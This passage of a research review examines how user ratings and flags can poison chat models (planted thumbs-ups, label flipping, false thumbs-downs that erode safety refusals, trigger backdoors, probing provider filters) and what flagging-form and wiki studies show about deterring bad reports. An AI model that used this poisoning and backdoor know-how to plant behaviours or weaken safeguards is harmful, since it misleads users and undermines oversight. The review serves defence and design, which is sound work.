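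Users of code assistants can sometimes write training examples themselves. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) points out that such systems collect corrected code as well as accepted and rejected suggestions, so someone can "correct" a suggestion by adding a security hole. Sun and colleagues attacked two systems that they had rebuilt for the purpose. One continually trained a code completion model on user feedback, and a small number of crafted examples gave the model backdoors that produced vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious software libraries. The other never retrained its model but retrieved past feedback and inserted it into later prompts as examples, so malicious instructions in the feedback reached other users directly.

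Sun and colleagues also describe how an attacker could discover a provider's filters by sending batches of feedback that satisfy different suspected rules, then checking after the next update which batches had an effect. If a product updates as quickly as Cursor's coding agent, the attacker might have an answer the same day.

### What the planted ratings changed

To test whether preference training can teach facts at all, Hillel and colleagues first lifted the restriction on users and wrote the planted examples directly. They trained Zephyr-7B with KTO, the method suited to single ratings, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 10% were planted and the rest came from a public preference dataset that stood in for honest feedback. After training, the model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open answers. Preference training can therefore change more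 than style, at least for a model of this size.

They then simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and rate responses. The planted behaviours were believing in an invented African animal called a wag, writing false financial headlines such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, and writing code that switches off the check that a website is genuine, which lets criminals intercept data.

| Planted behaviour | Planted examples | Training method | Multiple choice | Open answers |
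|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 51% or 65%, from 5% | Rare |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 80.7%, from 34% | Rare |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 honest | KTO | 73%, from 34% | – |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented facts, half of all data planted | 5,000 of 10,000 | KTO | – | 16% |
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | DPO | 11% | 5% |

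The two figures for the invented animal, 51% and 65%, come from two versions of the attack. In the more successful version, the request for a random choice also included a question the attacker expected other users to ask, such as what a wag is. The multiple-choice questions had two answers, so random guessing would produce the false one half the time. At 51%, the model had gone from rejecting the false answer to choosing each answer about equally often. That is a large change for 200 ratings, but even at 65% the model still chose the true answer about a third of the time.

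The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, which matter more because that is how people use a chat model. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40% planted, and the model still gave the answers it had learned earlier. In what they call preliminary experiments, they needed 5,000 planted examples in a set of 10,000 to get false statements into 16% of answers. No attacker could expect to supply half of a commercial provider's feedback. Part of the gap may come from the training settings, since the models tested on open questions were trained for three passes at a fifth of the learning rate to keep them from collapsing.

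By contrast, when the attacker could write the planted examples directly, 200 of them in a set of 2,000 were enough for 93%. A user's inability to write replies therefore helps protect against new facts, but it did not protect against insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that overriding what a model knows is harder than making it prefer something it already knows how to do, and the model had surely seen plenty of careless code. If they are right, the likelier targets in a commercial model are choices between things it might say anyway, such as which of two products to recommend or how warmly to describe a politician, though they did not test any of these.

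Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results "comparable" to those with KTO, but their own figures don't support that. The 11% for DPO may be the rate itself or a rise over the untrained model, but either way it is far below the 51% for KTO. Other work also finds DPO fairly resistant. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the DPO training pairs rewarded unrequested hostility to AI when the prompt touched on AI. The attack succeeded in 30% of tests on one open model, Pythia, and 7% on another, Qwen. One explanation given in the paper is that DPO widens the gap in likelihood between two replies without directly making the planted one likely. The models had partly learned to prefer the planted reply but often didn't produce anything like it. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible theoretical result in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from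 Human Preferences*. The further the attacker's goal is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near that model under attack, compared with training through a reward model.

This doesn't show that DPO solves the problem, because DPO needs two replies to the same prompt and most thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings apply to a single reply. Ordinary quality tests are also unlikely to reveal an attack, since scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

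It is unclear how the results carry over to much larger models. According to Souly and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues (2024) found larger models more susceptible to poisoned data, presumably because they learn more from each example. But larger models also contain more knowledge, and existing knowledge protected the small models in open answers.

### Why aligned labels add up

The most surprising figure in the table is the 73% reached with 100 planted examples among 10,000 honest ones. Hillel and colleagues think the honest labels don't cancel the planted ones because every planted label pushes the model in the same direction, while honest labels push it in unrelated directions. They did not measure these directions, but the arithmetic makes the explanation plausible.

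Suppose that one number in the model, w, determines how willing it is to say that the S&P 500 fell by 9% in a day. Each planted thumbs-up raises w by 1. An honest rating of a recipe or a poem has nothing to do with share prices, but all subjects share the same network, so it also moves w a little, say by 0.01 up or down at random. Random steps partly cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of their number:

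100 planted labels: 100 × 1 = 100

10,000 honest labels: √10,000 × 0.01 = 1

The honest labels make up 99% of the data but have only a hundredth of the planted labels' effect on w. Even a million honest labels would typically change w by a total of only 10. The 10,000 honest labels would cancel the attack's effect of 100 if each lowered w by 0.01, but labels on unrelated topics, such as a thumbs-up on a recipe, don't consistently push w in that direction.

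Training averages over examples, but a larger dataset also takes more training steps, so adding other labels does not by itself dilute the planted ones. In a single pass with the same settings, each label is used once, no matter how many others there are. Dilution does work if the provider trains on a random sample of fixed size. If it draws 10,000 ratings from a million that include 100 planted ones, it will pick up one planted rating on average. Meta's sample of heart reactions was not random, because it deliberately over-represented replies with a heart.

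Now suppose that honest users rate answers to the same question. Treat each rating as a vote for the true or the false answer, with 100 planted votes for the false one and m honest votes for the true one. A reward model fitted to these votes estimates the chance that the false answer beats the true one as

100 / (100 + m).

With 20 honest votes, the false answer wins 83% of the time, and with 300 it wins 25%. The attack's success therefore depends on the planted labels' share of the labels on that question rather than their share of the whole dataset. If users rate one reply in a thousand, 300 honest votes require about 300,000 replies to that question. The most popular questions may get that many, but a question about a small company or a local politician won't. Honest users also can't mark the false answer down before the attack succeeds, because the model isn't yet giving it to them.

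Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a version of this for a simplified form of DPO, in which the model scores replies by adding up fixed features. They study attackers who flip labels, that is, who swap which reply in a pair counts as better. Each flip adds a push that stays the same throughout training, so the pushes from several flips simply add up. To reach a target exactly, the attacker needs at least

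G / (2β)

flips, where β is the DPO constant and G measures how strongly the honest data pull away from the attacker's target. If β is 0.1 and G is 20, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. If honest users have left more labels that contradict the target, G is larger and so is the minimum. Where they have left none, the bound gives almost no protection.

### When the count matters and when the share does

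The best evidence that the number of examples an attacker plants can matter more than their share of the training data comes from outside preference training. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added to the training text a few documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough to make this backdoor work, but 250 were enough in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

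The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Llama 3.1 8B learned to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger, and the number of planted examples this took barely changed when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Collecting more data therefore doesn't make an attack harder, and it makes the planted examples easier to hide.

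Neither experiment involved ratings, and the attacker wrote the text in both. The triggers also made the attacker's task easier, because no clean example contained the trigger phrase, so none could counteract the planted examples. When Souly and colleagues kept training one set of models on clean text alone, a different backdoor, which switched the language to German, slowly faded. Frequent retraining on fresh feedback might remove a planted behaviour in the same way, unless the attacker keeps sending labels.

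Other research finds that the share of corrupted data does matter. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a proportion of a model's training text without targeting any particular behaviour, and found that the model became worse at predicting ordinary text as that proportion grew. Nika and colleagues studied an attacker who adds preference pairs to an existing dataset, and according to Yang and colleagues, the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

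These findings are compatible because the attackers have different aims. Nika and colleagues' attacker wants the whole model to behave like a chosen target on every prompt, so honest labels on every subject counteract the attack. If an attacker wants the model to repeat one false claim about one company, only honest labels about that company counteract it. A chat service's size therefore protects it well against people who want to make the model generally worse or ruder, but poorly against people with a narrow aim.

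More clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets an outdated name from an 1838 book. The model then answered Michael's questions on other subjects in a 19th-century manner only 8% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names still in use, the figure rose to 72%, but only for Michael. The first 600 examples left it unclear whether the old names had to do with birds or with Michael, and the clean examples pointed to Michael because other users got current names.

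This experiment used written answers and a trigger, and clean data on unrelated tasks did not produce the effect by itself, so the result may not carry over to ratings. It does suggest that a provider that tests a suspicious batch of feedback by training on that batch alone could be misled. It may also help explain why false facts seldom appeared in Hillel and colleagues' open answers. Their honest examples contained no requests for a random choice, so the model may have learned to connect the false answers with that odd request instead of with the subject.

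### Changing only the mark

In a label-flipping attack, the prompts and replies are genuine, and only the labels marking which reply is better are false. Because the text looks normal, these labels are harder to spot than requests for a random choice. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker is a hired annotator and ask how few labels they must flip to reach a given goal.

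Kusaka and colleagues started from RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips 5% of the preference labels to make a model's replies longer. Their method replaces these flips with a smaller set that should train nearly the same reward model. This is possible when there are many more labeled pairs of replies than features in the reward model, because many pairs then carry overlapping information and the attacker can choose the most effective ones. On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, the original attack flipped about 8,000 labels and made the replies of Llama 2 13B 163% longer on average. The new version used 20% fewer flips and made them 127% longer. Across three models, the method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% on this dataset and by 8% to 13% on one with 73,907 pairs. It did not reduce the number on a third dataset, which had only 3,820 pairs.

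Even the more efficient attack needed thousands of flips, whereas a few hundred ratings affected Hillel and colleagues' models. Every reply has a length, so honest labels on all subjects affect what the model learns about length, and the attacker has to outweigh them. The attacker in this study could also read the entire labelled dataset before choosing what to flip, which an insider might be able to do but a chat user can't.

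An attacker should need fewer flips to change a model's behaviour on a single topic, for the reasons given above. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes such an attack, in which a dishonest training platform finds the pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels, so that the reward model scores replies on that topic too high or too low. Yang, Xu and Lai have since applied their own analysis to defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by working out before training which pairs would do the most damage if flipped.

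### False thumbs-downs

An attacker may be less interested in adding a falsehood than in removing something the model does well, such as warning people about a dangerous product or refusing to help a stalker. The obvious method is to give good replies a false thumbs-down, but there is much less evidence about how well this works. Hillel and colleagues marked false answers up and correct ones down in the same experiments, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Flipped preference pairs also combine the two effects, because each one rewards the worse reply and penalises the better one. The closest test is by Ju and colleagues, who had half of their simulated users call every message unsafe. But they tested a small safety classifier, and few chat services would have such a large share of hostile users.

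False thumbs-downs are easier to send than false thumbs-ups. The attacker asks an ordinary question, gets the usual good answer and marks it as bad. The attack doesn't require a strange prompt that could be detected. Users can't write the model's replies, but they don't need to for this attack, because it targets something the model already says.

A thumbs-down is also less precise, because it makes one reply less likely without determining what replaces it. If a model answers a question about vaccines correctly and the attacker marks the answer down, the most likely replacement is the same correct answer in other words. The arithmetic of p(1 − p) applies here too, so the probability of an answer that the model gives 99% of the time barely changes at first, while that of an answer it gives half the time changes easily.

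So false thumbs-downs should work best where the model sometimes gives the kind of reply the attacker wants to suppress and otherwise gives a kind the attacker accepts. Refusals near the edge of a safety rule are one example, because a model that becomes less likely to refuse becomes more likely to comply. Other examples are optional warnings, and recommendations of a rival's product that appear in about half of the relevant answers. If thumbs-downs are also the scarcer rating, the recommended weighting for KTO would further increase their effect.

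These predictions follow from the training formulas. To test them, someone could repeat Hillel and colleagues' training runs with only the planted thumbs-ups and then with only the planted thumbs-downs. Each of the original runs took less than an hour on a single processor.

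## What a flagging form changes for the people who use it

When a provider asks for a category or a written reason with a thumbs-down, false ratings take more effort to send, but honest users have to fill in the same form. Most research on how people experience such forms is about social media, and much of it examines whether users find the process fair.

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how someone makes a decision, as distinct from the decision itself. People who lose a dispute tend to accept the result more readily if they think the procedure was fair. Social media companies depend on unpaid flaggers, so they have a practical reason to care whether flaggers think the procedure is fair.

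### An experiment with 54 forms

*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) tested 54 versions of a flagging form on 2,936 people in the United States. The study first appeared as a preprint, then in *ACM Transactions on Social Computing* in 2026.

Each respondent read seven posts that broke common rules, including one that recommended a glass of bleach with every meal against COVID-19, and chose one to report. The survey software then picked a form at random. The forms combined four components:

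- rule categories: none, a list of nine (such as hate speech or self-injury), or the same list with subcategories
- posting guidelines: none, short descriptions of what the platform bans, or descriptions with example posts
- a text box for describing the problem: present or absent
- the type of moderator: a closing message that promised review by people, promised review by software, or just said thank you.

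Respondents then rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The consistency statement was that the platform would review each post in the same way regardless of the flagger's traits, "including gender, age, and account history". The transparency statement was that the form gave enough insight into the important parts of the review, and the voice statement was that it let respondents fully express their objections. Nobody reviewed the reports, so these scores describe respondents' expectations after filling in a form.

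| Component added | Measure | Average without it | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box | Voice | 4.94 | 5.67 |
| Text box | Burden | 3.66 | 3.86 |
| Short guidelines | Transparency | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Guidelines with examples | Transparency | 5.15 | 5.44 |

The text box increased voice by almost half a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers vary, but increased burden by only about a ninth of one. The guidelines had a modest effect on transparency, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

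Rule categories made no significant difference overall. On forms without a text box, either of the two lists raised users' sense of voice by about 0.35 points, but the lists added nothing when there was a box. By a rough calculation from the published averages, forms with neither feature scored about 4.7 for voice, compared with 5.1 for categories alone and 5.8 for a text box alone. Categories therefore give users about a third of the improvement that a text box does, and a company doesn't need anyone to read the category choices.

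Adding subcategories didn't help. Shim and Jhaver report that respondents with the simple list expected slightly more consistency than those with subcategories (5.61 against 5.48), but the overall difference among the three versions was not significant. The moderator's identity also made no significant difference to any of the three measures. The latter result is weak evidence that users are indifferent to automated review, since respondents learned who would review their report from one or two sentences shown after they had sent it.

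The burden result depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. Respondents rated the form from "Very demanding" to "Very undemanding", and Shim and Jhaver interpret the higher average for the form with the text box as more burden. That is correct if "Very demanding" counted as 7, but neither the survey description nor the appendix gives the numbering. If the software numbered the answers in the order listed, respondents found the form with the text box slightly easier. The published interpretation is more plausible, because writing an explanation is extra work, but the direction of the effect is less certain than Shim and Jhaver suggest.

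Guidelines had no statistically significant effect on burden, but the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06, against 0.05), so a small effect is possible. None of the four components changed how likely respondents said they were to flag inappropriate posts in future.

### What respondents wanted from the process

The survey also asked for suggestions, and Shim and Jhaver analysed 1,741 usable answers. A common request, from 284 respondents, was for the platform to report and explain its decision. Another 137 wanted to follow a flag's progress, and 131 wanted to know more about how the review works. Some asked for more options on the form, including 90 who wanted to select several reasons at once, and 73 asked for a simpler process.

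Twenty survey respondents wanted platforms to protect against the abuse of flags by verifying that each flag came from a person rather than a program and had no political agenda behind it. The survey hadn't asked about abuse, so 20 is not an estimate of how many people worry about it. Platforms can try to detect automated flags, but screening for political motives is a worse idea because partisans also report genuine errors. Shim and Jhaver suggest telling users what the platform does about malicious flagging, such as how it penalises people who repeatedly send false flags.

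Other suggestions would make abuse easier. Forty-six respondents wanted immediate action on flagged posts, and one proposed removing a post until a reviewer had checked whether it broke a rule. Under that policy, every false flag would take a post down until it was reviewed. A chat provider makes a similar mistake if it trains on flags first and checks them later.

Sixty respondents wanted more protection for flaggers, and some thought that moderators should not know who had flagged a post. A platform can hide flaggers' names from moderators and still have a separate system compare the accounts to look for Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one person or group runs to look like independent users.

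### How flaggers imagine the review

A survey can show that people want to know more about the review, but interviews are better for finding out what they currently believe. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had flagged a social media post in the previous month. Most belonged to marginalised groups, which the researchers sought out because these groups encounter more abuse.

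The participants had very different ideas of what happens to a flag. Two were confident that software alone decides what to remove. Others pictured a staff of investigators, and one thought people only check the software's decisions. When a post stopped appearing in their own feed, three assumed the platform had removed it. One man "liked" offensive posts because he believed they would then go viral, attract more flags and get reviewed sooner.

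Such beliefs influence which flags people send. One woman did not flag a post that called a sexual assault victim a liar, because she expected Twitter to treat it as an opinion. Another participant flagged selectively after many earlier reports seemed to have no effect. A platform that never tells people what it did with their flags may therefore lose good reports from those who think nobody reads them.

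Few participants consulted the rules before flagging. They mostly followed their conscience and then looked for the closest category. This makes the effect of guidelines in the experiment harder to interpret, since people may appreciate seeing the rules and still flag whatever they think is wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend explaining the categories with examples, but warn that bad actors could use the information to avoid detection.

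Several participants had flagged posts at someone else's request. One woman did so only if she agreed with the reasons, whereas one man said, "I might flag the post without even checking it." If the friend who asks him is wrong, he has made a mistake rather than lied. A friend with a grudge could therefore organise a coordinated campaign in which only the organiser is lying. A text box would hardly prevent that, because the organiser can also tell people what to write.

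Fans report content on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Taylor Swift's fans, who searched X for fake pornographic images of her and reported them. They also cite a study of Chinese celebrities' fans, who publicly organised reports against critical posts on Weibo. Both groups acted out of loyalty, but only the images of Swift clearly deserved removal.

The participants knew that people misuse flags. One described friends and colleagues who had lost their accounts after hateful groups reported them for spam or other invented offences. None of the 25 admitted in their interviews to misusing flags themselves, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept quiet about it.

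Privacy worried some participants much more than others. Several didn't want flagging a post to reveal their personal details, and one feared that someone with bad intentions could get an entry-level job as a moderator. Another received insulting private messages after she publicly objected to a post and flagged it. Yet one man was happy for the platform to record his flags so that it would show him fewer posts of that kind. When the researchers asked who should be able to see a flag, several participants said everyone, because they expected public pressure to speed up the review. A visible count would also help organisers of a false-flagging campaign track their progress.

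All the participants thought platforms should find offensive posts themselves, and more than half thought every user should help by flagging. One compared flagging to picking up plastic bottles in the street. Zhang and colleagues like the comparison but insist that flagging must remain voluntary. Otherwise a company gets free labour, much of it from the people who face the most abuse. One participant wanted a single button for reporting, with an optional comment. In its December 2024 form, X asked users for a written explanation and more posts by the same account, which Zhang and colleagues think could put people off flagging altogether.

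### A fairer form need not be more accurate

Neither study measured flag accuracy, the share of submitted flags that are correct when someone checks them. In the experiment, every post broke a rule and the researchers told respondents to report one, so respondents had almost no opportunity to send a false flag. The researchers analyzed how respondents felt about the form, but not whether they picked a suitable category or wrote anything useful in the box.

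The experiment also can't show how many real users would finish each form. Of the people who reached the flagging stage, 148, or about 4%, left during it, and Shim and Jhaver saw no pattern across the forms. But respondents got $1.50 for completing the survey, an incentive that people flagging real posts don't have. Respondents' stated willingness to flag again is also a poor substitute for observing what they do. No respondent had a reason to cheat, so the results don't show whether a text box or a list of rules would deter an attacker.

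A form can make users feel more fairly treated without improving their flags. Suppose a chat service receives 1,000 flags a week through a bare button, and 600 are correct. It adds a text box but doesn't hire anyone to read the comments. If users respond as in the experiment, their sense of voice rises from 4.94 to 5.67. But if the same people keep flagging the same replies, 600 flags are still correct, and the training data are no better. Shim and Jhaver warn that a text box makes the procedure fairer only if reviewers can use what people write.

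The reverse can happen when a provider uses people's past reporting records to filter flags. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 flags come from accounts whose earlier reports were mostly wrong, and only 20 of those 200 are correct. If the provider sets those 200 flags aside, 580 of the remaining 800 are correct, or 72.5% instead of 60%. Users see the same form as before and have no reason to feel they have more of a voice. If the provider tells them about the new policy, the consistency score might fall, because the survey defined consistency as equal treatment regardless of "account history".

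Under that definition, it is unfair to weight flags by a user's past accuracy, which is a common defence against abuse. Some flaggers disagree. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether platforms should treat all users equally, most participants said no, and four of them wanted to give more priority to people with a good reporting history. Others wanted to favour celebrities and politicians because of their large audiences, which would help anyone who could recruit or impersonate one. A third group defended equal treatment on principle. A provider that weights flags by past accuracy therefore can't expect every user to think this is fair, but it can explain that the weight depends on the quality of earlier reports and not on who the person is.

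Giving users more control has a similar drawback. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) compares reporting systems to courts. On most platforms, moderators gather the evidence and build the case, as a judge does in an inquisitorial legal system. In an adversarial system, the parties do more of this themselves. According to the paper, this is better for procedural justice and privacy, but it also gives people more opportunities to abuse the process. For example, a user who can choose which parts of a conversation to submit can protect private details, but can also leave out the request that provoked a harmful reply.

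### Feedback forms in chat products

Researchers have only recently begun to study feedback forms in chat products. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) compared 32 AI products that ask for feedback, from ChatGPT and Gemini to shopping assistants. They then asked 24 experts at eBay to assess a selection, including four of eBay's own features. Each expert graded three products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the feedback option was to find and how clearly it was worded. Common problems included options that were hard to find, confusing terms and too little attention to what users gain from giving feedback.

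Frik and colleagues also built a prototype form and tried it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers, which is enough people to reveal confusing buttons but too few to estimate how a form affects response rates or flag accuracy. The project, a collaboration with eBay, aimed to make feedback pleasant to give and useful to product teams rather than hard to fake.

Thumb buttons attract few ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They used the thumbs on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. That is about six times the rate at which Meta's users left hearts, which fits the idea that visible buttons get more use. Still, it is only about one rating for every two users. The effort of rating can explain only part of this, because a thumb takes one click and no explanation.

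Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, looked for other reasons. They cite the WildFeedback dataset, in which fewer than 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained any written feedback, and that feedback was often as vague as "wrong". Liu and colleagues' study of written reactions found feedback far more often, but that was in the later turns of long conversations. From interviews with 16 regular users, Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. Verifiability matters most for flags of factual errors. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know the answer, so they may not notice if the reply is dangerously wrong.

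They then built a version of the chat interface with six aids, each addressing one of the barriers, and had 20 people do one task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. People gave more and better feedback with the aids, so more elaborate interfaces don't necessarily reduce participation. But this feedback helped participants finish their own task, while a flag sent after a bad answer mostly benefits future users. The same effort may therefore feel pointless when flagging.

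Much of what people want from a flagging form probably applies to chat too. A thumbs-down alone lets users say even less than a flag with a category, so a text box should increase their sense of voice there as well. Frik and colleagues also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2023), in which training a model on several types of feedback together, such as ratings, comments and reasons for failure, gave the best results. A comment can show that a complaint like the one about the pasta recipe applies to only one user. An attacker can write a plausible reason, but a reviewer can check it against the conversation.

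Other findings depend on posts being public. Many people can see a harmful post on Facebook, and several may flag it independently. A chat reply normally has one reader, who also wrote the prompt, so there is usually no second flag to confirm or contradict the first. The reviewer also needs to see the prompt, because a reply that looks outrageous may be what the user asked for. So a flag may expose a private conversation to the provider's staff, although there is no human author who could retaliate against the flagger.

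The motive for flagging also differs. Zhang and colleagues' participants often flagged posts to protect friends, children or strangers who might see them. A user who gets a bad chat reply can ask again, and nobody else will see the bad reply. Flagging it protects others only if the provider uses the flag to improve the model, and the user has to trust that it will.

Chat providers also have a harder time telling users what became of their feedback. A social media company can say that it removed a post, but a chat provider can't easily say what one rating changed when it trains on thousands of them. It can still tell someone who flagged a dangerous reply that a reviewer agreed, and whether it has added the case to its tests. For an ordinary thumbs-down, it may not be able to honestly say more than how it uses ratings in general.

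## Whether extra steps remove more bad reports than good ones

A provider that requires a reason, a login or a longer form before it accepts a flag is assuming that people send false reports mainly because they are easy to send, that extra work deters abusers more than honest users, and that it can do without the honest reports it loses. To test these assumptions, it is better to look at what people did when a real service added or removed a step than to ask them what they think of forms. Shim and Jhaver's respondents found a text box only slightly more demanding, but the researchers had paid them to finish the survey. The best evidence of what people did comes from wikis, which are websites that let readers edit the pages.

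### When 136 wikis began to require accounts

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom), mostly about topics like video games and television shows. Each wiki had let people edit without an account, then suddenly required them to log in. The new obstacle was small, since people could register under a pseudonym.

Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before the change with the eight weeks after it. They estimated a separate trend for each wiki, so that wikis already growing or shrinking wouldn't distort the result, and measured the jump at the moment of the change. They counted an edit as bad if another user later reverted it by restoring the page to exactly its previous state. They also measured lasting text, in which a word counts for more if it survives in more later versions of the page.

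| Per week in a typical wiki | Before | After | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted edits | 44 | 10 | −77% | −69% to −83% |
| Edits that stood | 617 | 409 | −34% | −21% to −45% |
| Lasting text (word revisions) | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% | −30% to −56% |

These figures support the first two parts of the bet. Most bad edits stopped as soon as they cost a minute's work, and the step put off a much larger share of bad edits than of good ones. The share of edits that were sound rose from

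617 / (617 + 44) = 93% to 409 / (409 + 10) = 98%.

But good edits were so much more common that the wikis lost 208 good edits to prevent 34 bad ones, or about six for each. (Hill and Shaw say seven, but their figures give six.) Comparing opposite ends of the confidence intervals gives a rough range of three and a half to nine. For the requirement to be worthwhile, a bad edit would have to do about six times as much harm as a good edit does good. Hill and Shaw doubt that it does, because reverting a bad edit is usually easier than writing a good one.

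Some of the lost edits were probably reverts that were no longer needed. A revert of vandalism counts as an edit that stood, so 34 fewer bad edits could mean up to 34 fewer reverts. Leaving those out would lower the loss to about five good edits for each bad one prevented. Fewer reverts can't explain most of the decline, though, since lasting text fell by even more than the number of edits.

People who already had accounts only had to log in after the change, but surprisingly, their sound edits fell by about 37%, according to the published coefficients. Hill and Shaw attribute this to the loss of contributions from people without accounts, which, even when poor, prompt regular editors to correct and extend them. Few people without accounts created one. The number of new accounts making a first edit rose from 6.6 to 8.1 a week, and this increase was no longer statistically significant when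 Hill and Shaw left out the largest wikis.

The study has no control group, and administrators had requested or at least accepted the change on their own wikis. If some of them acted during a wave of vandalism that was about to end anyway, the 77% figure is too high. Hill and Shaw estimate that sound edits fell on 86 wikis and rose on 50. They don't claim that their figures apply to wikis that never made the change.

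Still, two other studies they cite found losses of a similar size. Jay and colleagues (2016) estimated that volunteers on a citizen science site classified over 60% more items when they didn't need an account, which means requiring one reduced the number classified by at least 37%. In an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study, productivity fell by 25% to 30% when Wikipedia merely asked people to register.

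### How far an edit can stand in for a flag

An editor sees the corrected page at once, but a person who flags a chat reply sees no change, so flaggers have less reason to put up with an extra step. A provider might therefore lose more than a third of its honest flags. But chat feedback is private, so one user's flags can't prompt another user to contribute, and chat has no obvious equivalent of the loss among regular editors. Most chat users have also already logged in, so the extra step for them would be a form or a written reason. Hill and Shaw warn that different obstacles may have different effects.

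False labels can also do more lasting harm than bad edits. Anyone can revert a bad edit, but once a false label has entered a training run, its effect stays in the model until the provider retrains it or restores an older version. Many false labels on one narrow subject can also add up in a way that scattered vandalism doesn't. Blocking one false flag may therefore be worth losing six honest ones, and Hill and Shaw accept that very damaging contributions would change their conclusion. But this only justifies an extra step if the step stops the people who send the damaging flags. A wiki about a television show attracts more casual vandals than organised campaigns, so evidence from such wikis may not show whether it would.

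The price also depends on how much of the feedback was bad to begin with. If a step removes a share r of the bad reports and a share a of the good ones, then

good reports lost per bad report removed = (a / r) × (good reports / bad reports).

On the wikis, the extra step removed 34% of good edits and 77% of bad ones. Because there were 14 good edits for every bad one, it removed about six good edits for each bad one. With equal numbers of good and bad reports, the same step would remove less than half a good report for each bad one. A provider can't judge whether a step is worth adding without knowing what share of its flags are accurate.

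### Wikipedia's feedback box

Wikipedia's Article Feedback Tool was more like chat feedback than editing is, because readers gave their opinion and left it to others to act. An early version asked for one to five stars on four qualities, such as trustworthiness. Version 5, which the Wikimedia Foundation put on about a tenth of English articles, had a text box for comments. *Article Feedback tool faces community resistance*, a February 2013 article by the Wikipedia editor The ed17, reports that readers sent about 4,100 comments a day and that editors moderated fewer than 10% of them. The Foundation expected over 30,000 a day if it extended the tool to every article.

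Wikipedia's editors disagreed widely about how many comments were useful. Aaron Halfaker ran an assessment for the Foundation in which 18 editors judged a sample, with two of them reading each comment. At least one found the comment useful in 66% of cases, and both did in 39%. A sceptical editor who read about 200 comments from another sample put the useful share closer to 10%. The Foundation had invited editors who had recently moderated more than ten comments, and they may have liked the comment tool more than most editors did. The sceptic gave the lower estimate during an argument about whether to abolish the tool.

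The disagreement changes the estimate of how many useful comments an extra step would lose. The table shows what would happen if a step affected useful and useless comments the same way the account requirement affected good and bad edits.

| Useful share before the step | Useful comments lost per useless one removed | Useful share after |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (the wiki edits, for comparison) | 6.1 | 98% |
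| 66% (at least one judge) | 0.85 | 85% |
| 39% (both judges) | 0.28 | 65% |
| 10% (the sceptic) | 0.05 | 24% |

An extra step that isn't worthwhile for wiki edits looks worthwhile for comments under all three estimates. However, the table's assumption is generous to such steps, because someone who writes a sincere but useless comment like "great article" might be as willing to complete a form as someone who points out a wrong date.

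The unread comments are a better argument for adding a step. If editors read 400 randomly chosen comments a day and 39% are useful, they find 156 useful ones. With the step, about 1,630 comments arrive each day instead of 4,100, but 65% are useful, so editors who still read 400 find 260 useful ones. The step loses about 540 useful comments a day, but editors would not have read most of them anyway. The third part of the bet, that the provider can spare the lost reports, is therefore most plausible where people review flags and have fallen far behind. It is much less plausible where ratings go straight into training, because a computer can use every rating.

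The Foundation at first wanted more comments. The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, described an early trial in which a link stayed in the corner of the screen while people read. Oliver Keyes, who worked on the tool, was sure the link would bring in more feedback and wanted to find out how it affected quality. Halfaker, Keyes and Taraborelli (2013) then reported field experiments with the tool in *Making peripheral participation legitimate*. According to *The Success and Failure of Quality Improvement Projects*, a later paper on Wikipedia, they found that reader feedback adds value as long as the design makes poor contributions easy to weed out.

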